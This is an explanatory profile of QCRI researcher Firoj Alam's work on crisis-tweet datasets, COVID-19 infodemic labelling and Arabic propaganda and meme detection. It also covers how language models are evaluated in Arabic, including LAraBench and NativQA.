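# Firoj Alam on disinformation, propaganda detection and the evaluation of language models in Arabic

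## Who is Firoj Alam, and how did he come to study disinformation?

Firoj Alam is a computer scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha. He builds software that detects false, manipulative and hateful material online, and he tests how well large language models (LLMs) handle Arabic and other languages that get less attention than English. LLMs are trained on very large amounts of text and carry out tasks described to them in words. Both the detection and the testing depend on collections of posts, articles and images that people have labelled by hand. Alam has spent much of his career making such collections, nearly always as part of a team.

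In this field, misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm. Disinformation is similar content that people spread deliberately to deceive or manipulate. Propaganda aims to sway an audience, often through rhetorical devices such as loaded language or name calling, and it need not contain false statements.

Alam earned his first degree at BRAC University in Bangladesh in 2007 and worked there as a research programmer until 2010. He then moved to the University of Trento in Italy, where he completed a master's degree in human language technology (2011) and a doctorate in computer science (2016). According to his HBKU staff profile, *Dr. Firoj Alam*, he has been at QCRI since 2016, first as a research associate and since 2024 as a senior scientist. The Qatar National Research Fund pays for much of the work, including a project he leads on critical digital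 literacy, which HBKU lists as running from 2023 to 2028.

For his doctorate, which was unrelated to fake news, he looked for signs of empathy and emotion in call-centre conversations. This was part of behavioural signal processing, a field that tries to infer people's states and traits from how they speak and what they say. According to HBKU, his doctoral work also covered personality traits and included a system for summarising spoken conversations, which he built for SENSEI, a European Union project. The doctorate does have something in common with his later work. No instrument can settle whether a speaker sounds empathetic or a tweet is harmful, so researchers have to ask people.

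### Sorting posts during disasters

QCRI was already working on disasters when Alam arrived. Its CrisisNLP site offered labelled tweets from 19 crises between 2013 and 2015. After an earthquake, thousands of tweets can arrive every minute, which makes it hard for a relief coordinator to find the few that report something useful, such as a blocked road or a missing person.

CrisisNLP covered only text. Alam, Ofli and Imran (2018) added photographs in *CrisisMMD*. They gathered 14.2 million tweets from seven disasters of 2017 (three hurricanes, two earthquakes, the California wildfires and floods in Sri Lanka), then discarded tweets without an image, tweets not in English, one-word tweets and near-duplicates. That left 36,403 tweets, and the budget was enough to label 16,097 of them, with 18,126 images. Paid crowd workers judged whether each text or image was informative, meaning useful for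 humanitarian aid. If it was, they assigned it to one of seven categories: damage to infrastructure and utilities, damaged vehicles, rescue or donation efforts, injured or dead people, other affected people, missing or found people, or other relevant information. They also rated the physical damage shown in the images. *Deep Learning Benchmarks and Datasets for Social Media Image Classification* (2020) lists the damage levels as severe, mild, and little or none.

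Suppose that after a hurricane someone posts "The bridge into town is gone, nobody can get across", with a photo of the wreckage. Both the text and the photo are labeled informative and classed as infrastructure damage. The photo is also labeled "severe", because the instructions list a bridge that nobody can cross as an example of severe damage. If the same words had come with a charity's logo, the text would have kept its labels, but the image would have been labeled not informative.

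Two later datasets grew out of this work. HumAID contains only text, but far more of it, with 77,196 tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019, which its makers selected from over 24 million, according to *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025). *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) lists HumAID's ten classes besides "can't judge": caution and advice; sympathy and support; requests or urgent needs; displaced people and evacuations; injured or dead people; missing or found people; infrastructure and utility damage; rescue, volunteering or donation effort; other relevant; and not humanitarian. MEDIC contains 71,198 images, according to *Enhancing Few-Shot Classification of Benchmark and Disaster Imagery with ABHFA-Net* (2025), with labels for disaster type, informativeness, humanitarian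 category and damage severity.

Researchers still use these datasets. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) calls CrisisMMD's damage scale "a cornerstone" of the field and adds written explanations to the data. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) builds on HumAID and reports that earlier systems reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.75 on it. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) and recall (the share of right items that the system flags) into a score from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 averages this score over the classes, so a rare class such as missing people counts as much as a common one. *HUMAID-NER* also identifies a gap in HumAID and CrisisMMD, which label whole tweets but don't mark spans, the exact words that matter, such as the name of a bridge.

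### Seven questions about a tweet

During the pandemic, Alam and his colleagues used MicroMappers, a platform on which volunteers had labelled posts from disasters, to label tweets about COVID-19 in English and Arabic. In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier research had focused on whether content was true and neglected how it could affect people. Some posts spread panic, racism and fake cures. Others gave sound advice or asked officials questions that deserved an answer, and a true-or-false label could not identify them.

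So the team asked seven questions about each tweet. They wrote the questions with journalists, fact-checkers, platforms, policymakers and the general public in mind. They did not assign each question to one audience, but the wording and examples make it fairly clear who would likely use each one.

| Question | Possible answers | Likely users |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the tweet contain a verifiable factual claim? | Yes; no; can't judge | Journalists and fact-checkers, who need a claim to check |
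| 2. Does it appear to contain false information? | Five steps, from "definitely not" to "definitely" | Platforms considering a warning label; fact-checkers |
| 3. Will it affect or interest the general public? | The same five steps | Journalists; platforms, which might promote it if true |
| 4. Is it harmful to society, a person, a company or a product? | The same five steps | Platforms |
| 5. Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | No need; too trivial; yes, not urgent; yes, very urgent; not sure | Fact-checkers and journalists |
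| 6. Is it harmful to society, and why? | Not harmful; joke; panic; hate or prejudice; bad cure; rumour or conspiracy; other harm; not sure | Platforms and policymakers |
| 7. Should a government entity pay attention? | No; not sure; eight kinds of yes, such as "blames authorities" or "asks a question" | Policymakers |

An annotator might be given this invented tweet: "A hospital in Milan confirms that hot salt water every hour cures the coronavirus. No need for a doctor. The ministry is hiding this." The annotator first sees only the text and answers yes to question 1, because whether a hospital confirmed this is a matter of fact. The platform then shows the tweet as it looked on Twitter, with the other six questions. Question 2 asks whether the tweet seems false and doesn't require a fact-check, so "probably false" is a reasonable answer given that the tweet has no link to any hospital.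 Claims about cures are definitely of public interest (question 3). Readers might stay away from a doctor, so the tweet is definitely harmful (question 4) and very urgent to check (question 5).

Question 6 is harder because annotators give one answer, and both "bad cure" and "rumour or conspiracy" fit. "Bad cure" seems the better choice, since the cure is the part that could hurt someone. For question 7, the annotator can choose "categorised as in question 6", though "blames authorities" would also be defensible. A tweet that only asked "Why are the airports still open?" would get a "no" on question 1. The platform would then skip questions 2 to 5, but the tweet could still reach a policymaker through question 7.

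In a pilot on 504 English and 218 Arabic tweets, Alam and colleagues measured annotation agreement, the extent to which people who label the same material independently give the same labels. They used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was above 0.9 for question 1 and 0.8 for question 5, but only 0.4 to 0.5 for most of the others. It was about 0.5 for question 6 even though the team classed that question as objective, perhaps partly because some tweets had two defensible answers. Annotators met to settle their differences, and the whole team discussed any that remained.

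To automate the labelling, the team fine-tuned language models such as BERT, which had already learned from general text, by training them further on the labelled tweets. An LLM can instead be asked the question directly, with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot), as Alam and colleagues later did with GPT-4. For English tweets and yes-or-no answers to question 2, BERT reached an F1 of 0.87, against 0.79 for always giving the most common answer. When the answer could be any of the five steps, the best model reached 0.52, against 0.43. These F1 scores weight each class by its size, which raises the score of a system that always gives the most common answer.

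The full collection grew to 16,000 tweets in Arabic, Bulgarian, Dutch and English, which Alam, Shaar and colleagues (2020) released with *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic*. The seven questions also became a shared task, an open contest in which teams build systems for the same problem and organisers score them on the same hidden test data. Ten teams entered, according to *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (Shaar, Alam and colleagues, 2021). The task covered Arabic, Bulgarian and English and used only yes-or-no answers. The winners' average scores over the seven questions were 0.897 in English, 0.837 in Bulgarian and 0.781 in Arabic.

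Those averages overstate how well the systems did. In the English test, a dummy system that always gave the most common answer scored 0.830 overall and a perfect 1 on question 3. On question 2, whether a tweet looks false, the dummy scored 0.927 and no team beat it. The real gain was on question 1, whether a tweet makes a checkable claim, where the dummy scored 0.612 and the winning team 0.835. The systems had learned to spot checkable claims in English, but the contest gives little reason to think they had learned to spot false ones.

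### Why falsity and harm need separate labels

Other researchers did not always use all seven answers. *The State of Infodemic on Twitter* (2021) used the same data to separate true from false tweets, and discarded tweets whose labels concerned only public interest, harm or government attention. By then, Alam, Cresci and colleagues were arguing against this focus on veracity. In *A Survey on Multimodal Disinformation Detection* (2021), which appeared at the COLING conference in 2022, they object to the phrase "fake news" because it draws attention to veracity alone. They define disinformation as both false and meant to harm, and they found that researchers usually study the two properties separately.

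Falsehood and harm don't always occur together. A wrong date on a photo caption is false and mostly harmless, while hate speech can do damage without making any factual claim. In the survey's main figures, which come from COVID-19 tweets, 56% of the false content in Arabic was harmful, compared with 24% in English. A system that treated all false content as harmful would therefore misclassify about three quarters of the false English tweets. Of the 305 English tweets with a claim in the pilot, annotators judged 125 harmful and only 37 false, and were unsure whether another 45 were false. Even if every false and every unsure tweet was also harmful, that leaves at least 43 that they judged harmful but not false.

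This is good evidence that one label cannot replace the other. It is weaker evidence about Arabic and English in general, since all the tweets are on a single topic and the pilot took only those with at least 500 retweets. The seven questions also do not solve the problem that disinformation involves intent. An annotator can judge from a tweet whether it seems false and whether it could hurt someone, but rarely whether the sender meant it to.

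In the survey, Alam and colleagues make a similar argument about images, speech and video. A genuine photograph with a false caption misleads even though the picture, and perhaps the caption, looks fine alone, so a system has to consider them together. Yet they cite a review of 23 fake-news models in which 91.3% used text and only a handful used images or video. They want systems that take in several kinds of material and judge both falsity and harm, and they say a major obstacle is the shortage of data labelled for both. Much of Alam's later work on propaganda in Arabic news and memes supplies data of this sort.

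### Deciding what to check

Question 5 in the COVID-19 scheme is about check-worthiness, the older problem of deciding whether a claim deserves a professional fact-checker's time. There are far more claims than anyone can check. "China has 24 times more people than Italy" is verifiable, but the instructions list it as too trivial for a professional because anybody can look it up. Annotators are meant to base their answer on questions 2, 3 and 4, because a claim worth checking is probably one that looks false, matters to the public or could do harm. A fact-checker with a long queue needs to know about both falsity and harm, which is a practical reason to detect them together.

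Alam helps organise the main contest on this problem, the CheckThat! lab at CLEF, a European conference that compares systems on common data. He is first author of the overview of the lab's 2025 edition, which is listed among the publications of Tanbih, a QCRI project that tries to make readers more aware of bias and propaganda in what they read. The lab's first five editions followed the order in which a fact-checker works, from picking the claims worth checking to finding evidence and reaching a verdict. Since 2023 the lab has added supporting tasks. In 2025 teams had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, reduce untidy posts to the claim they make, check claims about numbers, and process scientific discussion on the web.

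## How well can AI detect propaganda in Arabic news and memes?

Propaganda need not contain false statements, so fact-checking is of limited use against it. Alam and his colleagues therefore train systems to detect its rhetorical devices, which they call propaganda or persuasion techniques.

The first Arabic datasets from Alam and his colleagues were small. The WANLP 2022 shared task used about 950 tweets labelled with 19 propaganda techniques, and the 2023 ArAIEval contest used 3,189 tweets and news paragraphs labelled with 23. In *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?*, Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam (2024) labelled a much larger dataset, ArPro, which has 8,000 paragraphs from 2,810 Arabic news articles and also uses 23 techniques.

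### What a detector learns from the labels

The ArPro paragraphs come from 300 news outlets. Some are from articles that repeated or rebutted claims fact-checkers had examined, which the team expected to contain more propaganda. The rest are a random sample of up to 30 paragraphs per outlet, which gives the dataset a wide range of styles and topics.

Three annotators read each paragraph separately, highlighted every span in which they saw a technique, and named the technique. Two experts, called consolidators, then reviewed the highlights together, settled disagreements and added techniques that the annotators had missed. The team uses the consolidators' final labels to train and score models.

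The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.243 for the choice of techniques and 0.296 for whether a paragraph contained any propaganda. On the second question, the annotators agreed more with the consolidators, with an average of 0.622 and a range of 0.461 to 0.810 across annotators, but the consolidators had seen the annotators' work before deciding.

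A model trained on ArPro therefore learns to imitate a handful of consolidators. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that whenever somebody settles disagreements before training, the system takes on that person's point of view and a real split among readers disappears from the data. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three annotators disagreed about sexism in 34.1% of Arabic comments. All three had labelled the clear test cases accurately, so they may have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. Propaganda probably poses the same difficulty. Two careful readers can both notice that an article says "regime" instead of "government" and disagree about whether the word is loaded.

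The labels are also very uneven. Loaded language, or emotionally charged wording, accounts for 10,388 of the 17,521 labelled spans (59%). Straw man, or misrepresenting an opponent's position, accounts for only 25. Of those, 19 are in the training data and four are in the test data, so a model has little chance to learn to recognise the technique, and the test can hardly show whether it did.

A paragraph in ArPro counts as propagandistic if it contains even one propaganda technique, and 63% do. A report that calls a bombing "barbaric" can therefore fall into the same class as a deliberate smear. A high score means that a system finds the kind of wording the consolidators flagged, but it is much weaker evidence that the system could recognise a propaganda campaign.

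### From yes or no to the exact words

Hasanain and colleagues set four tasks of increasing difficulty, which can be illustrated with an invented sentence: "Our heroic soldiers guard the homeland while a shameless gang of traitors dines with the enemy."

1. **Propaganda or not.** The answer is yes.
2. **Which of six broad categories?** The sentence contains manipulative wording, an attack on reputation and an emotional justification.
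3. **Which of the 23 techniques?** It uses loaded language, name calling and flag waving, which is an appeal to national feeling.
4. **Which words?** "Heroic" and "shameless" are loaded language, "a shameless gang of traitors" is name calling, and "guard the homeland" is flag waving. Spans can overlap, as "shameless" does here.

Scoring the fourth task is awkward because a system may find the right phrase but cut it off a word early. The ArPro team used a version of F1 that gives partial credit for overlap. Such scores differ in their details. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, define a simple one that shows the principle:

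- precision = the average, over the system's spans, of (overlap with the best-matching human span ÷ length of the system's span)
- recall = the average, over the human spans, of (overlap with the best-matching system span ÷ length of the human span)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the system marks "gang of traitors" as name calling, while the annotators marked the five words "a shameless gang of traitors". All three of the system's words are in the annotators' span, so precision is 3/3 = 1. They cover three of the span's five words, so recall is 3/5 = 0.6, and F1 is 0.75. An exact-match rule would give zero. If the system also marks "the enemy" as name calling and the annotators did not, precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.55.

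### GPT-4 against smaller models

The team tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 zero-shot on each task and compared it with two much smaller models that they had fine-tuned on ArPro: AraBERT, built for Arabic, and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. The table gives micro-F1, then macro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques affect it most. The AraBERT span score comes from a follow-up study by the same team.

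| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4, zero-shot | AraBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda or not | 0.510 / 0.503 | 0.488 / 0.457 | 0.767 / 0.750 | 0.627 / 0.386 |
| Six categories | 0.215 / 0.161 | 0.518 / 0.301 | 0.656 / 0.321 | 0.595 / 0.244 |
| 23 techniques | 0.078 / 0.055 | 0.367 / 0.168 | 0.543 / 0.086 | 0.608 / 0.128 |
| Exact spans | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.118 / 0.130 | 0.387 / not given | not given |

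In the first row, micro-F1 is the share of correct answers, and GPT-4 did slightly worse than random guessing. A system that always answered "propaganda" would have beaten both. Because 832 of the 1,326 test paragraphs are propagandistic, it would be right 62.7% of the time. Its F1 would be about 0.77 on the propaganda class and zero on the other, giving a macro-F1 of 0.386. XLM-RoBERTa got exactly these scores, so it almost certainly labelled every paragraph as propaganda. AraBERT's macro-F1 of 0.750 shows that it had learned to tell the two classes apart.

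Hasanain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models consistently beat GPT-4. This is true on micro-F1, but GPT-4 has the best macro-F1 for the 23 propaganda techniques. The reason is probably that GPT-4's earlier training had covered techniques such as the straw man, for which the fine-tuned models had 19 examples. All the macro-F1 scores for the 23 techniques are low, and a different prompt might have changed GPT-4's.

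GPT-4 also did badly at marking spans in six European languages, where its micro-F1 ranged from 0.047 in German to 0.112 in English and French, so Arabic alone doesn't explain its trouble with spans. Part of the problem was that GPT-4 often quoted a suitable phrase but gave the wrong position for it in the paragraph. The scores above are already corrected for this.

### GPT-4 as a consolidator

The follow-up study, *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* (Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam, 2024), tested whether GPT-4 could do part of the labelling. The researchers gave it three roles on ArPro's 6,002 training paragraphs. As an annotator, it received only the paragraph. As a selector, it also received the techniques that the human annotators had named, and as a consolidator, it received the paragraph, those techniques and the words the annotators had highlighted. With its span positions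 corrected, GPT-4's micro-F1 was 0.117 as annotator, 0.297 as selector and 0.670 as consolidator.

The last score is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4, as consolidator, only chose among spans that people had already marked, and the human consolidators started from the same spans when they produced the final labels. A simple rule, such as keeping every span that two annotators marked, might also have scored well, but the study's results tables don't include that comparison. Human consolidators can also move a span's boundaries or change its label, which GPT-4 did not do in this setup.

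A more useful test is whether the resulting labels can train another model. AraBERT scored 0.387 on ArPro's test data when trained on the human consolidators' labels, 0.335 when trained on labels consolidated by GPT-4, and 0.127 when trained on GPT-4's own annotations. On the test data from the 2024 ArAIEval contest, the version trained on human labels scored 0.406 and the version trained on GPT-4's consolidated labels scored 0.334, both ahead of the contest winner's 0.300. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could save some expert time, although the method still needs three people to read every paragraph. The team also planned to release the individual annotators' labels, as *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* recommends.

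### Do newer models do better?

These GPT-4 results date from 2023 and 2024. Independent work from the same period found similar weaknesses in English. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) tested several ways of prompting GPT-4 to find six techniques, and the best macro-F1 was 0.16. A fine-tuned system from 2019 scored 0.14. The paper also cites 0.67 for a system from a 2020 contest, but in one of that contest's tasks, systems were given the spans and only had to name the technique, so the 0.67 and 0.16 may not measure the same task.

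*Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could tell if a text was propaganda, using 200 English news sentences and 200 journalists' tweets. Half of each set was propagandistic. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 reached F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.76, clearly better than chance but far from reliable. The models generally flagged too much, and in their false alarms they most often named loaded language as the technique. Some of those false alarms may be defensible, given how much people disagree about propaganda.

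In this study, models again scored higher when they consolidated people's labels than when they worked alone. On the tweets, GPT-4o scored 0.76 alone and 0.84 when it consolidated two people's labels, and all five other models improved too. When the models consolidated one another's labels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored lower than they had alone. As in the Arabic study, the final labels came from the same human annotations that the models saw, which gives an advantage to the setup that combines people and models.

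The case for fine-tuning depends on how much labelled data there is. Afroz and colleagues had 3,126 training spans from Indian news in English, compared with ArPro's 13,212. Their best prompting method beat a fine-tuned model by 0.277 to 0.210 on a standard contest score, but lost by 0.364 to 0.412 on the overlap score explained above. Fine-tuning still had a wide lead in Arabic in 2025. On an enlarged version of ArPro, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters reached a macro-F1 of 0.780 on the yes-or-no question, while GPT-4o reached 0.567. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

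### Do written reasons explain the decision?

The GPT-4o comparison comes from *PropXplain* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted detectors to give reasons as well as labels, since a reader who sees only the label "propagandistic" learns little about how an article might be manipulating them. They extended the Arabic data to about 21,000 paragraphs and tweets, added about 6,000 English items, and had OpenAI's o1 write a short explanation for each. They then fine-tuned Llama to produce both a label and an explanation.

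Human raters scored o1's explanations highly for "faithfulness", with averages of 4.35 in Arabic and 4.72 in English on a scale from 1 to 5. These scores measure only how well an explanation fitted the label, and the raters could not see how any model had reached its decision.

The explanations may not show why the detector chose a label, for two reasons. First, the prompt gave o1 the correct label and asked o1 to justify it, so o1 had no decision of its own to explain. Second, the fine-tuned Llama model learned to write its label before its explanation. It generates text in order, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label. Afroz and colleagues make a similar criticism, calling PropXplain's explanations post hoc.

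An example in PropXplain shows how easily a model can give a plausible reason for either label. In the passage, a speaker recalls asking people for a "half billion dollar bond". The original Llama model labelled it propagandistic because it seemed to use a personal anecdote to persuade. The fine-tuned model described it as a straightforward statement without manipulative language, which agreed with the human label of "not propagandistic".

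Training Llama to give explanations also made it slightly less accurate. In Arabic, its macro-F1 was 0.760 with explanations and 0.780 with labels alone; in English, it was 0.675 and 0.686. A media literacy teacher might accept that loss, since a good explanation can help a student however it was produced. But a moderator who wants to know why the system flagged a post shouldn't treat the explanation as a record of the system's reasoning.

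Afroz and colleagues reverse the order, so that their system reasons first and then picks out spans. The reasoning could therefore affect the answer, but showing that it does would require altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Instead, they had people judge whether the reasoning was clear, relevant and coherent.

### Memes

Propaganda is even harder to detect in memes, because a system has to consider the picture and the words together and often needs cultural knowledge. Alam and his colleagues began with 950 English memes, labelled with 22 propaganda techniques, for a contest at SemEval-2021, part of a long-running series of shared tasks in language technology. A second contest in 2024 covered several languages.

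An Arabic dataset, ArMeme, followed in 2024, with labels for whether each meme is propagandistic. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArMeme has 5,725 memes and lists which later Arabic datasets reuse older material. The 2024 ArAIEval contest took its 3,062 memes from ArMeme, and a later dataset on hate drew on those. Good results on several of these datasets are therefore not fully independent.

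Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025), in *MemeIntel*, added written explanations to ArMeme and to an English collection of hateful memes to create MemeXplain. They trained vision-language models, which take images and text together, first on labels alone and then on labels and explanations. The models beat the best earlier results by about 3 percentage points on ArMeme and 7 on the English memes. Accuracy improved even with explanations included in the training, although training in stages may account for much of the gain.

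In *MemeLens*, Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can handle many kinds of meme. They combined 38 datasets in nine languages, covering 20 tasks such as detecting hate, propaganda and sarcasm. Their model had an overall macro-F1 of 0.625, compared with 0.580 for models they trained separately on each dataset and 0.533 for GPT-4.1 without examples. In Arabic, the separate models did better than the single model, with 0.666 against 0.613. On this evidence, someone who only needs to screen Arabic memes would do better to train a model on the specific task.

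AHA-Memes, from July 2026, covers hate rather than propaganda, but it tests newer commercial models. Three annotators labelled 5,000 Arabic memes, and a meme counted as hateful only if it attacked people for a protected characteristic such as religion, nationality or sex. The table shows how well some of the systems identified whether a meme was hateful.

| System | Macro-F1 | Share of hateful memes found |
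|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 0.711 | 45.7% |
| MARBERTv2, fine-tuned, text only | 0.709 | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 0.643 | 31.8% |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.628 | 28.2% |

GPT-5 missed nearly three quarters of the hateful memes, whereas Sharma and colleagues saw over-flagging with English propaganda. Kmainasi and colleagues found that, in the memes Gemini missed, it had recognised the picture and read the dialect correctly but mistaken sectarian or misogynistic attacks for humour. A text-only model did about as well as Gemini overall, which suggests that the words in these memes carry much of the information.

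The annotators agreed far more than ArPro's had, with a kappa of 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful. They had a clearer definition and several rounds of training. But three people with the same training can make the same mistake, and viewers elsewhere may see a meme differently. Kmainasi and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from five countries agreed on only 74% of meme labels.

The test also contains far more hate than a moderator would normally see, because the team used an AI model to pick out likely examples before the annotators started. About a third of the test memes are hateful. The best system wrongly flags about 13% of harmless memes, a rate calculated from the published scores. If five in a hundred memes were hateful, it would catch about three of them and flag about 12 harmless ones, so roughly four out of five flags would be wrong.

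## How well do language models work in Arabic, and how does he test them?

GPT-4 might have done badly on ArPro because propaganda is hard to recognise, or because its Arabic was weak. Alam and his colleagues had begun gathering evidence on this before they built ArPro. In *LAraBench*, Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues (2023) used 61 public datasets to compare LLMs with the best earlier systems on 33 tasks, from splitting Arabic words into their parts to answering questions and transcribing speech. Most of the earlier systems were models trained for a single task. A later survey, *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), credits *LAraBench* with pioneering systematic testing of LLMs in Arabic.

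The table shows some of the results for GPT-4 with three examples in the prompt. The measures differ from task to task, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4, three examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (ARCD) | 0.085 | 0.704 | 0.613 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.332 | 0.774 | 0.713 |
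| Offensive language | 0.454 | 0.874 | 0.905 |
| Propaganda techniques in tweets | 0.139 | 0.537 | 0.649 |
| Factuality of COVID-19 tweets | 0.582 | 0.491 | 0.831 |
| Parts of speech in news articles | 0.030 | 0.367 | 0.953 |

GPT-4 did best on tasks that required a general understanding of a text, and it beat the previous best results on three of the four question-answering datasets. It did worse when it had to apply a dataset's own categories, such as propaganda techniques, and it did very badly on grammar. Some of the trouble with grammar was due to format, because GPT-4 sometimes skipped words, added words or wrote its labels in Arabic when the scoring required English. These errors could lower its score even if it had analyzed the sentence correctly.

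The COVID-19 result, from the team's own dataset, is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it looks. As in the 2021 contest, always giving the most common answer would have scored well, at about 0.82 if the random baseline chose between two labels with equal probability. GPT-4 clearly disagreed with the annotators a lot, but the best earlier system barely beat that score.

### Formal Arabic and the dialects

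Arabic speakers mostly write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but talk and often post online in regional dialects. Abdelali and colleagues concluded that LLMs do worse on dialects, and their clearest evidence comes from speech recognition. Google's USM model had a word error rate of 15.7% on MSA broadcasts, 22.1% on Egyptian ones and 51.2% on Moroccan ones. Systems trained specifically for Arabic speech also did worse on the dialects, with error rates of 11.4%, 21.4% and 44.1% respectively.

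The gap between MSA and dialects is less consistent in text. The LAraBench paper cites part-of-speech tagging, where GPT-4 scored 0.367 on MSA and 0.323 on dialects when given three examples. Without examples, it scored higher on dialects (0.511) than on MSA (0.479). The size of the gap also depends on the dialect. When GPT-4 translated one collection of sentences into English, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 37.7 for MSA, 37.9 for dialects of the Nile region and 27.8 for the Maghrebi dialects of North Africa.

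Independent tests from 2026 still find a gap between MSA and dialect. Nawar (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 systems, including commercial models released three days earlier. The MSA questions had become too easy to separate the best models, but each model scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi questions. Models seem to find writing in a dialect harder than reading it. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found that models translated dialects into MSA more reliably than the reverse, and that their dialect output could be fluent and accurate but not in the intended dialect. Middle East AI News, in *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI*, reported that leading models on the same benchmark picked a culturally suitable reply about 95% of the time but succeeded only about half the time when they had to produce dialect.

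### Had the models seen the answers?

A model may have been trained on a public dataset, so a high score on it could reflect memorization. Abdelali and colleagues checked for this by including several datasets released after September 2021, when GPT's training data ended, and by prompting GPT-4 to reproduce examples from nine datasets. GPT-4 could not reproduce any.

This evidence is too weak to confirm their conclusion that the models had not seen the data. A model can learn from a test item without being able to recite it, and nine datasets are a small part of the 61. The check also may not hold for later models, because developers can train them on datasets that were new in 2022.

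BALSAM, a community benchmark for Arabic, keeps its test sets hidden so that developers cannot train on them, accidentally or deliberately. It covers 78 tasks with more than 52,000 examples, according to *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), though most of the material is in Modern Standard Arabic. Hiding the tests also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

Running so many comparisons by hand would be slow and error-prone, so the team built LLMeBench, an open-source framework. A researcher supplies a dataset, a model, a prompt and a rule for converting the model's answers into the dataset's format, since a model may answer "preposition", "P" or "PRP" when the correct label is "PREP". The framework then sends the items to the model, applies the rule and calculates the score. It supports tasks including classification, regression and sequence tagging, and users can add their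 own models, according to a poster about the project, *Benchmarking Arabic AI with Large Language Models*.

### Should the instructions be in Arabic?

Most LAraBench prompts paired English instructions with the Arabic text to analyse. When the team tried Arabic instructions on seven datasets, GPT-4 improved by about 1% on three and got worse on two.

In *Native vs Non-Native Language Prompting*, Kmainasi, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared prompt languages more closely, using 11 tasks such as detecting hate speech, propaganda and claims worth checking. They wrote each prompt in three versions: one entirely in Arabic, one with Arabic instructions but English labels, and one with both in English. They ran 198 experiments in LLMeBench, testing each version on three models, with and without examples.

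English prompts did best on average, followed by mixed prompts and then Arabic ones. The difference was small for GPT-4o, whose zero-shot scores across the 11 tasks averaged 0.66 with English prompts and 0.64 with Arabic ones. It was largest for Jais, a model built for Arabic, which averaged 0.48 with English prompts and 0.38 with Arabic ones. These averages are only a rough guide because they combine different measures. The result for Jais is less surprising given that 59% of its training data was English and its developers had translated most of its instruction examples from English. The finding is useful for prompting the models of 2024, but models trained on more instructions originally written in Arabic might behave differently.

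### Questions people actually ask

Developers often test a model in a new language by translating an English test. Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues (2024), in *NativQA*, object that this brings in translation errors and, more importantly, leaves out what people in a place want to know. A translated American test can show whether a model knows American history in Arabic, but it won't show whether the model can help someone who lives in Doha. Their alternative, NativQA, works as follows:

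1. Native speakers write 10 to 50 questions on each of 18 everyday topics, such as food, travel, religion and immigration.
2. GPT-4 writes ten similar questions for each one, and the team removes duplicates.
3. A program enters the questions into Google and collects the "People also ask" box, which contains related questions from real users, with answers and links. Related searches become new starting points, and the program repeats the process three to seven times.
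4. Annotators rate how reliable each website is, and the team keeps only answers from reliable sites.
5. For the test set, annotators also discard unclear or opinion-seeking questions, judge the answers and complete them from the linked page where necessary.

Suppose a resident of Doha asks how to renew a residence permit. Google might return a related question about how long someone can stay after a permit expires, with an answer from a government website. The annotators would accept the site, then check whether the extract answers the question.

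The published version, *NativQA* (2025), has about 64,000 question-answer pairs in seven languages from nine regions. The method works less well where there is little material on the web. In the first version, the team collected 21,009 pairs in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, and kept 572. The questions also come from people who use Google, and the answers come from what Google showed. *SpokenNativQA* (Alam, Hasan and Chowdhury, 2025) extended the idea to speech with about 33,000 spoken questions and answers.

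The team still used translation. For *AraDiCE*, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues machine-translated seven datasets into dialects, had people correct the results, and added new questions about regional culture. *DialectalArabicMMLU* calls *AraDiCE* the most comprehensive attempt up to then at testing LLMs in dialects, with 45,000 corrected examples in Egyptian, Syrian and Gulf Arabic. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* itself, native speakers did all the translating, which costs more but should produce more natural text.

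### Choosing an answer and producing one

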